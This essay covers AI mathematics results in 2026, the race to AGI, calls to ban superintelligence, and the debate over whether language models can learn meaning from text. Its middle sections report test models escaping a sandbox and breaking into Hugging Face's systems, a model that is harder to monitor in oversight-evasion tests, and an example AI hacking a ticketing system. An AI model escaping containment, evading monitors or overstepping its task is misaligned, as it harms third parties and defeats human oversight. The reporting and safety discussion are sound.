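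Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member challenged an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to tackle the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Claude failed, but it built on mathematicians' earlier work to raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), took this as evidence that AI could do interesting research as well as solve problems people give it.

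Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then found the full proof with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces part of Alpöge's letter about how they divided the work. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for "function fields", a simpler setting. One proof there depends on how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a toy problem, and he found the right analogous situation for the real one. This led them to a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X steps for a sum of length X, one of dozens of moments that Alpöge says left him in awe. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

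The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the right statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, the shared library the proof uses.

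Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, finds the result amazing but denies that it means AGI has arrived. He thinks an AGI would not have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it. He writes that the two worked together for months, though the timeline in Alpöge's letter covers only six weeks. Marcus is right that nobody just typed in the problem and got the answer. But Alpöge's guidance doesn't prove that Claude needed it, and very few human mathematicians could have done Claude's share. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

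People played a different part in the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Checking all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best algorithms had reduced this to about 1.3ⁿ. The hypothesis said that the growth must always be exponential, meaning that for some constant δ > 0 no algorithm can finish within 2^(δn) steps. In October 2026 AI models found an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's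 models reached the result independently.

Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input. OpenAI afterwards asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and publish the result, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, written for a Chinese science newspaper. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group rewrote it. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that the result neither shows that P equals NP, a much larger question about which problems computers can solve quickly, nor gives a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

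Anthropic reported in July 2026 that one researcher working with its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the attack effectively halved its key strength. Axios also lists lattice cryptography, the branch HAWK belongs to, among the fields in which Astra produced results. Finding such a weakness is useful before anyone relies on a scheme, but the same skill would be dangerous against a scheme already in use.

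All this strongly supports general methods. In 2024 Google DeepMind used systems built for mathematics to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and two years later general-purpose models were solving problems that no one had been able to solve. But the models had special-purpose help, because people designed Lean and wrote much of Mathlib by hand. Mathematics also suits training in which a program checks each attempt. Williams accepts that AI may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

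The evidence for the claimed benefits is more mixed. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician closely involved with Lean, said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, pairs this remark with Terence Tao's advice that mathematicians should care less about being first and more about digesting proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Mathematicians rightly value these qualities, but it would be odd to conclude that little has happened, because hundreds of papers worked out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and mathematicians can now rely on those consequences. There is less evidence of benefits in medicine. Fried reports that Astra set new records on biology, chemistry and medical evaluations, but doing well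 on evaluations is still far from developing a treatment.

### Money, talent and who deserves the credit

Goertzel told Musser that AGI researchers of his generation also named such a distant goal because they thought the field needed to dream big again after the disappointments of the AI winter. The fuller argument is that general systems need far more money and talent than any foreseeable product would justify, that people give both more readily to a great cause, and that the research is useful even if it falls short of the goal.

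The goal did attract money. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, begins with the conjecture from the Dartmouth proposal and explains that the company adopted a new legal structure, in particular to raise more capital for building AGI. In January 2025, at the White House launch of Stargate, a plan for vast data centres, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank told the president that AGI was coming "very, very soon" (Hendrix, 2025, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*). OpenAI later trained Astra at its Stargate site in Texas. Altman concedes that buying huge amounts of computing power looks weird while revenue is relatively small, but explains it by a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* treats such statements partly as a rationale for the company's business decisions.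 That seems fair, although investors still had to find the rationale convincing.

It is harder to say whether the goal also deserves credit for the results. Some of the most important parts came from ordinary research on particular tasks. Google's researchers, for example, developed the Transformer for machine translation and tested it mainly on that. By 2026 product development and the pursuit of AGI had become hard to tell apart. Franzen describes OpenAI offering Astra to businesses as a way to stop clicking and typing, on the same day that Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Anthropic, whose model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, does not use the term "AGI" much. It writes instead of "transformative AI", by which it means systems that might equal people at most intellectual tasks, and that is close to AGI.

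The goal probably mattered most before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because until then OpenAI had little to sell but still needed investors to pay for large models. After that, products could attract money too. No one can know what would have happened without the goal of AGI, but a company that only wanted a better translation service or customer-service program would have had little reason to train something like GPT-3 in 2020. The ambition to build very general systems therefore deserves some credit for how early the results came, though probably not for the methods.

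### The race argument

None of this shows that building AGI is safe, and the companies don't say that it is. OpenAI's charter holds that the company "must be on the cutting edge" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Behind this lies an argument with three premises:

- Premise 1: Somebody will build AGI whether or not careful developers take part.
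- Premise 2: The outcome depends a good deal on how careful the leading developers are.
- Premise 3: Only developers at the front can make AGI safe or persuade others to.
- Conclusion: Careful developers should be at the front.

Anthropic defends the third premise in the most detail. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge alone. Anthropic also wants to know how safety changes as models grow. If future models are very dangerous, it expects that only experiments on large models can produce convincing evidence of the danger. The company admits that such work might speed up the technology it worries about. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did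 not release Claude until the gap to the best public models had narrowed.

That worry matters because the belief that somebody will probably build AGI isn't enough to justify a careful company joining the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer would cause a catastrophe with probability 20% and a careful one with probability 10%. If the careful company stays out, AGI still arrives with probability p, so the overall risk is 0.2p. If it joins, AGI certainly arrives, and with an even chance that the careful company gets there first, the risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Joining then lowers the risk only if p is above 0.75. A wider gap in safety would strengthen the case for joining, and a faster race would weaken it.

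The value of p also depends on what the companies do. Anthropic's founding team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI before setting up a rival, so concern about safety produced one more competitor. Governments respond to the same pressure. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described the Trump administration and many industry leaders as "hellbent" on beating China to AGI. Each side can cite the other's efforts as proof that AGI is coming anyway. A verifiable agreement would serve every side better than a race if each would rather stop, provided the others did too. But if one side wants to win regardless, an agreement won't hold, and the first premise is much stronger.

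OpenAI's charter once offered a partial answer. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no such offer in the company's 2026 principles, which instead anticipate periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. In a blog post that Desmarais cites, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Sharing might help against a monopoly, but it would not make an unsafe model safe.

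### Opponents who expect AGI to work

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, signed the statement, and both thought AI companies might well succeed in building superintelligence.

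A year later Bengio rejected the race argument as it applies to individual employees. In "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026), he urged safety-minded employees to leave, though they are the people who might make a leading developer careful. Whether this would reduce the danger depends on the same premises as before. Losing safety staff makes the leading models worse if those staff have real influence over what the companies release, but they do more good outside if they mostly lend the companies respectability.

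The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would turn the demand for a ban into American law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

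The Riemann proof strengthened these fears. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computers to do so. Williams recalls this story, but nothing like it happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, worries about the methods behind the proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that these methods should work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade. His argument holds only if AI research, like mathematics, has quick and reliable tests. Some parts of it do, such as making a program run faster, but judging whether a new model is trustworthy does not.

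A more immediate warning came in July 2026, when, according to Fried, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI's research vice president Amelia Glaese replied to such worries that more autonomous models have to be more trustworthy, and that the company had taken particular care to teach Astra to stay within what users intended.

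OpenAI also delayed Astra for extra safety tests and restricted its strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. But it acknowledged to Fried and other reporters that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and it called the decline serious. Someone who already doubts that careful developers can stay in control will probably give that admission more weight than the precautions.

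Google DeepMind has responded with a research programme. Dragan and colleagues separate deliberate misuse from "misalignment", in which a system pursues something its users never intended. Their example is an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken. They want AI systems to help people judge other systems' answers, and monitors to block or report suspicious actions. They also call for international coordination, as the opponents do, but don't make their own work conditional on it.

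Anthropic comes closest to its opponents. It describes a "pessimistic" scenario in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and says that in this case no one should build very advanced AI. Anthropic would then sound the alarm and try to help prevent such systems. It also says this scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so people should act as if they may be in it until they have sufficient evidence otherwise. Someone who signed the October 2025 statement could accept all of this and still ask why the company keeps building stronger models. Anthropic answers that the evidence can only come from studying them. The two sides therefore disagree over whether to build stronger models to get that evidence. It would be easier to side with Anthropic if there were a clear sign that would make it stop, but the company warned in its 2023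 statement that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot.

### Fearing success and doubting the target

Bengio and Yudkowsky think AGI is a real possibility and worry about what it would do. Bender and her allies, who make the linguists' case, object to the goal itself and regard the hopes and fears about AGI as versions of one belief. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper, told Hendrix that AGI lacks a concrete meaning and is a story that people in power use to advance the technology they already wanted.

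Like every new ability, the 2026 results in mathematics make the fear of success more reasonable and the danger harder to dismiss as a story. An AI that can find weaknesses in cryptography may do harm whether or not it understands anything or counts as AGI. The results don't resolve Mitchell's objection, though, because a machine can prove a great theorem without anyone having said what "general intelligence" means.

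Both groups still want companies to give up the race to AGI and the public to have a say. The October 2025 statement makes strong public support a condition for building superintelligence, while Eryk Salvaggio, who appeared with Mitchell, complained to Hendrix that the AGI story often replaces political debate about what to build. People in both groups would welcome government rules requiring developers to explain what a system is for and let outsiders test it before release.

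They disagree about which systems to restrict. A ban on superintelligence would not cover a crude program that wrongly cuts off people's welfare payments, the kind of harm Bender and Hanna want regulators to deal with first. A very capable research model with a clear purpose and good documentation might satisfy much of what the linguists ask for and still be what Bengio fears. The ban also has the same problem with definitions, because a court would have to decide whether a particular model was superintelligent or had the listed precursor traits. Legislators could avoid part of this problem by restricting specific abilities, such as breaking into computers without human direction, without the two camps having to agree on what AGI is.

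## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

The linguists' case begins with meaning. If a language model only imitates the way people write, its fluency is little evidence of how close anyone is to general intelligence. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), gave this idea its best-known form. The paper grew out of a long Twitter dispute sometimes called the 2018 Semantics Megathread and, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, won a prize at the ACL's 2020 meeting. The leading models then were BERT and GPT-2, which were far weaker than today's, but Bender and Koller meant their argument to cover any system, however large, that learns only by predicting strings of text.

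### Form, standing meaning and intent

Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a signer's hands. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about by saying something. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents. Meaning is the relation M, which contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it. Someone who says "It's cold in here" might want a window shut or might be complaining about the landlord, so a listener needs more than the words to tell which.

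Standing meaning is a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with what it means by convention, whatever the occasion. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent. The listener works out the standing meaning, then infers the intent from it, using knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" and the person has to realise this means putting a hand inside the coat.

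With these definitions, the argument is short:

- Premise 1: Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
- Premise 2: A language model's training data contains only expressions.
- Premise 3: Nobody can learn a relation from data that shows only one side of it.
- Conclusion: A language model cannot learn meaning, whether that is M or C.

The claim about training data is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems that learn purely from predicting text. The argument depends mostly on the claim about one-sided data. That claim is obviously right for an arbitrary relation, since you can't tell from a list of telephone numbers whose they are. Text is less arbitrary, because its writers' intents affected what they wrote. The text that the model sees may therefore retain some trace of those intents. Bender and Koller use thought experiments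 to argue that the traces are not enough to learn meaning from.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they begin exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and can often replace each other. It has never seen the things the islanders talk about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

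The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mostly social and a reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the catapult. But B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar-sounding things like mangos and nails, so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller argue that this would be because she alone gave the reply its meaning.

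Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't understand what she means. A would discover the deception, but the bear eats her before she can. GPT-2 generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it much the same plea.

Bender and Koller acknowledge that answering A's request for help with the bear takes reasoning and creative thinking as well as a grasp of what words refer to. The octopus has also overheard only two people's chat, whereas a language model can learn from the web, which has many survival guides. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text does not matter, because people constantly form new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That holds for a learner that only memorises, but one that picked up general patterns could reply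 sensibly to a message nobody had sent before. Whether language models do this has to be tested by experiment.

### Java, arithmetic and a library in Thailand

Bender and Koller also give two narrower examples. In the first, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. It is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and has to say how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous because the training data leaves out what the model would need to pass, which is the point they are making. Bender later told TIME that anyone who expects a system to learn what isn't in its data is "expecting magic".

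In a third example, in the paper's appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It couldn't, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. A few weeks before the conference, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model can't have copied most of its answers. One could reply that sums only relate expressions to other expressions, so GPT-3 didn't need anything outside language to solve them, but then arithmetic was never a good example of what text leaves out.

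In a 2023 essay, Bender put the reader in the octopus's place. You are in the National Library of Thailand and know no Thai. You have unlimited time and someone takes care of your physical needs, but you have no one to talk to, and every book that contains pictures or any other script or language has been removed. Bender asks whether you could learn to understand written Thai. People tend to suggest looking for a story they already know, or starting with the numbers. Bender replies that these strategies rely on knowledge the reader brought into the library.

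The history of decipherment supports her. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of ancient Crete and Greece, in 1952 without a bilingual text, but he did it partly by guessing that certain words were Cretan place names. His work also shows how much a text can reveal to someone with a little outside knowledge. A few correct guesses let him work out the signs on thousands of tablets because the writing already contained the patterns he needed.

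### What counts as more than text

Bender and Koller accept that a machine could learn meaning from text joined to grounding, the connection of words to things outside language, to the extent that the added data reflects what people intend. Their examples of such data include photographs and records of whether a conversation succeeded. Data sets in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another also go beyond form. In the Java example, they agree that a learner might get the meaning of the language from unit tests, which state what result a piece of code should give. They add that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, which they count as partial grounding.

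These concessions cover the later stages of training that most models now go through. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that human feedback gives a model a signal about whether communication succeeded, and they think the sceptics were prescient about this. Running the programs a model writes supplies the results that were missing from the Java example.

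The 2020 argument therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra fails to understand language. To apply it to Astra, someone would also have to argue that the extra signal is too limited or of the wrong kind. That could be true, since knowing which answer a person preferred doesn't amount to knowing what the person meant by the question. But this is a claim about how much a model has learned from a particular kind of data, and pointing out that text is only form isn't enough to establish it.

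Researchers in the field were divided on the question even before ChatGPT. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2022 survey asked them whether learning only from text could ever give a model a non-trivial understanding of language, and about half said yes. The share rose to about two thirds for models that also learn from other kinds of data, such as images.

### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

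Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the premise that meaning relates expressions to something outside language. Some meaningful words, such as "justice" and "wit", have no obvious object to refer to, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Concrete terms such as "postage stamp" are also a problem for the premise. A country could make its stamps out of glass, make them larger than a house, or sell them entirely online. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so a list of them can't be what the term means to us. The important thing about a stamp is that you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone delivers the letter.

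On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Force, mass and acceleration are another example. Most people can say little about what forces ultimately are, but F = ma is meaningful to them because it relates the three concepts. Text is a good source for learning such relations because people's concepts shaped it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They conclude that the octopus has some parts of the concept of a coconut but lacks others, such as what one looks like.

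The reply only partly addresses Bender and Koller's argument. Piantadosi and Hill say that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning, but the 2020 definition is about communicative intents. Bender and Koller explicitly allow these to concern bank accounts or purely imaginary worlds, so "justice" is not a counterexample. Conceptual role theory also requires more than knowing which words are similar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that it traditionally requires sensitivity to what follows from what and to how concepts combine. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that even theories that base meaning on inference need some tie to the world, so that seeing a cat can lead to the word "cat" and words can lead to action. For example, a learner could know from text that "left" and "right" are opposites and that most people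 write with the right hand, but still be unable to tell which side is which.

But someone who could not tell left from right would still know a good deal about both words. The reply's real strength is that it treats meaning as a matter of degree, whereas Bender and Koller's conclusion is all or nothing. Christopher Manning, the Stanford computational linguist who called Bender's view narrow, argued similarly in a 2022 essay. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held and heard one knows more about the word than someone who has only read that it is a bit like an oboe, but the reader has also learned part of its meaning.

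### Whether the definition decides the matter

Piantadosi and Hill's objection that the argument assumes its answer also applies more generally. If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, and a language model by definition gets only language, these definitions nearly settle the conclusion before the octopus thought experiment begins. Bender and Koller expected this objection. They reply that they made their working definition as general as they could, and that any definition without the link would ignore the purpose of language, which is to convey intents.

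That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it can make the conclusion hard to test. By 2020 researchers had begun to build translation systems that learned from separate text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller admitted that if such systems ever equalled ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could say the same about any task a machine came to do well, so no performance would count as evidence of understanding.

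Bender and Koller also make a testable prediction. They say that the octopus's language will eventually diverge from that of someone with real communicative intents, and that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose any system trained only on form. This prediction is much more useful than the claim about meaning to anyone who wants to know what language models will be able to do, and GPT-3's performance on arithmetic is evidence against at least one version of it.

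### Reference through a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023), a philosopher and a linguist question whether a speaker needs any contact with a thing to refer to it. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing, but if a student named Luke texts the same sentence to a friend, he has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Gödel proved it.

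Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken sentence he has just read. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't be what makes "Peano" refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, argue that the name refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, partly because they defer to those who know the difference. So a language model's input always consists of words with histories, not bare form, and if the model counts as a member of the community, its own words may refer to the same things as the community's words.

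Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a language model is a member of a speech community. They allow that membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models have one. They also point out that Bender and Koller asked whether a system can learn the relation between words and things, while their own question is whether the system's words stand in that relation. Both sides could be right, since a model's word "beech" might refer to beeches even if the model, like many people, couldn't identify one. The argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that a model's output is meaningless, but a much weaker answer to the claim that the model doesn't understand it.

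In their last example, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he learns to use it well enough to write "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that his words refer to things outside. But Izzy presumably wants to get out, so he has a communicative intent, whereas Bender and her opponents disagree, among other things, about whether a language model has any. Cheng and Cotterell cite a June 2026 rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen by Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy.

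### How much text gives away

Christopher Potts, another Stanford linguist, answered Bender and Koller in 2020 by questioning the premise about one-sided data. People mostly try to say true things, so the sentences they write carry information about the world. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. (Yoav Goldberg is the researcher who later accused Bender of attacking a straw man.)

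"Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form" studies "assertions", statements that two expressions have the same value in a given context, like a programmer's check that x equals 3. Its imaginary learner can ask whether any assertion is true and always gets a correct answer, which is more help than real text could give. The learner succeeds if, after a finite number of questions about each expression, it can represent the expressions in a way that lets a second program tell whether any two have the same value in any given context.

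This works for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through a list of all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals "2+2", and stops at the first that does. It uses that string's position in the list to represent "2+2". It gets the same position for "4", so the second program can determine that the two are equal. The search always ends because the list includes "2+2" itself.

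The method can fail when values depend on context. Suppose a language has a secret number m, which may be infinite, and each program in it checks whether some number n is less than m. The learner must determine whether the check always comes out true. It tries n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000 and gets "true" each time. But it has to stop after finitely many questions, and m might be just above the largest number it tried, so it can never distinguish an infinite m from a very large finite one.

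Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder. Their negative result also depends on requiring the learner to make no mistakes about any number, however large. They note that with an upper limit on n, the learner can keep halving the range. About 20 questions are then enough for numbers up to a million. A person with the same information could not find out whether m is infinite either. So the theorem shows that assertions do not always give enough information, but they might still be enough for nearly everything people talk about. The positive result is a problem for Bender and Koller because it shows that a learner can recover part of a language's semantics from statements about expressions. They could still say that knowing "2+2" and "4" are equal is different from knowing what either one stands for.

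Cheng and Cotterell's result is about communicative intent. Let M now stand for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance and C for the context, which includes the earlier conversation as well as the physical and social setting. The uncertainty that remains about M after someone has seen only U splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is ambiguity that would remain even if one knew the context, and the second is what the context would clear up. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of guessing the right one from the utterance cannot exceed

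1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(k − 1)

where H₂(p) is a correction of at most one bit. The more the context matters, the lower this ceiling is, and no amount of training data raises it.

A test of the bound used Mandarin, in which speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can supply. Of about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth lacked a pronoun. The theoretical ceiling on accuracy in identifying the pronoun was about 93%. A simple rule, which took the pronoun from the line if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time. Six language and vision-language models hardly improved on it.

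This supports Bender and Koller's view that words alone often don't determine what a speaker intends. But the same limit would apply to a Mandarin speaker who saw one subtitle and nothing else. A model ordinarily sees the conversation so far, which Cheng and Cotterell count as context, though they leave the effect of including it for later work. Their theorem is about how much a single utterance can convey. A system might still learn from text how people's intents depend on context when the context is also written down.

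### Parrots and active readers

If language models don't mean anything, something else must explain why their output seems so meaningful. Bender and Koller had already suggested an explanation in the story of the catapult, where A makes sense of an empty compliment. The stochastic parrots paper of 2021 developed the idea, arguing that if a model only strings words together by probability, readers must supply the coherence they find in its output. People understand language by imagining what the other person knows and wants, and they do this even when the text comes from a model.

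The psychological part of this is well founded. In the 1960s people became attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, even when they knew it was a program. But although readers can find meaning where there is none, whether they are doing so in a particular case depends on the output. A can read a good deal into "great job", but she couldn't build a working catapult from bad instructions. The proof checker Lean attributes no intentions to anyone, and it accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to find, so the proof's coherence didn't come from a generous reader.

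Bender could accept this and still deny that Claude meant anything by the proof, since a correct calculation doesn't require communicative intent. Piantadosi and Hill think even this denial goes too far. They argue that a model's internal states, unlike a parrot's repetition, have a rich structure that causes what it writes, and that large models probably plan in some implicit way. "Stochastic parrot" is a fair reminder of how engineers train the first stage of a model and of how easily people see a mind in text, but it is now quite misleading as a description of what the latest models can do.

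### Bender's position in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California on whether chatbots really understand language. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which Bubeck wrote with colleagues at Microsoft, argued from the performance of an early version of GPT-4 that worked only with text. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, the model suggested spreading the eggs over the book in three rows of three and laying the laptop on top. The octopus could not answer this kind of practical question about physical objects. Bubeck took the model's answer as evidence of understanding, but on Bender's account someone still has to give the words their meaning.

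She restated the position in a lecture at the University of Washington in February 2026, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, with the slogan "The meaning is not in the text". In one example, a person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A second person says yes. The first person concludes that the second thinks the umbrella is a good idea, and the second objects that they never said that. Knowing English gives a listener only the standing meaning of "yes". The listener then uses common sense and the link to the question to work out what the speaker is publicly committed to, which is that it is raining. The advice about the umbrella is a further inference, which the speaker can disown.

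The emphasis has changed since 2020. The octopus argument was about what the training data lacks, and developers can add data. In the lecture, Bender describes communication as a joint activity in which people use language to convey and recognise each other's intents. She says that nobody designs machines to be in relationships or to make meaning jointly. This claim is harder to refute, because adding photographs or human ratings would not obviously answer it. But it has less to do with how well a machine will perform, because a system might do excellent research without taking part in human relationships.

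She also objects to comparing language models with disabled people. Agüera y Arcas had cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts, and Bender sees the same argument in Chen and colleagues' *Nature* comment of February 2026. She thinks the comparison dehumanises deafblind people by likening them to something that is plainly not human. Keller also learned language by touch, from a teacher who spelled words into her hand, so she had more than text to learn from. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Straits Times column *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) that Keller still comes up in the debate, and that language models have proved "far more grounded than critics expected".

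In September 2026 the magazine Undark interviewed five experts, including Bender, about whether AI can match human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, notes that Bender said the difference lies in how people attach meaning to words. He complains that the experts don't explain how people do this, and suspects that they don't know. Bender and Koller had offered part of an explanation in 2020, based on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In one experiment, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was looking at the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. In another, English-learning infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from a person in the room but not from television. These experiments are good evidence about how children learn, but they don't show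 that every learner has to learn that way, and Downes is right that much of the process remains unexplained.

### Climbing the right hill

The title *Climbing towards NLU* refers to the worry that a field can make steady progress up the wrong hill. Bender and Koller describe two ways to judge a field's progress. From the bottom up, researchers succeed when they solve a specific challenge they have set themselves, and by that standard NLP in 2020 was doing very well, with new records every year. From the top down, they ask whether these successes are bringing them closer to the field's final aim. Both the researchers who wrote grammars by hand and the statistical researchers who replaced them had been climbing the wrong hill. Each group felt it was making steady progress until it ran into problems its methods could not solve.

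BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items, so that the telltale words it had relied on no longer pointed to the right answer. Bender and Koller recommended humility about language, more carefully made tasks, testing across many tasks, and close analysis of successes as well as errors, all of which most supporters of AGI could accept.

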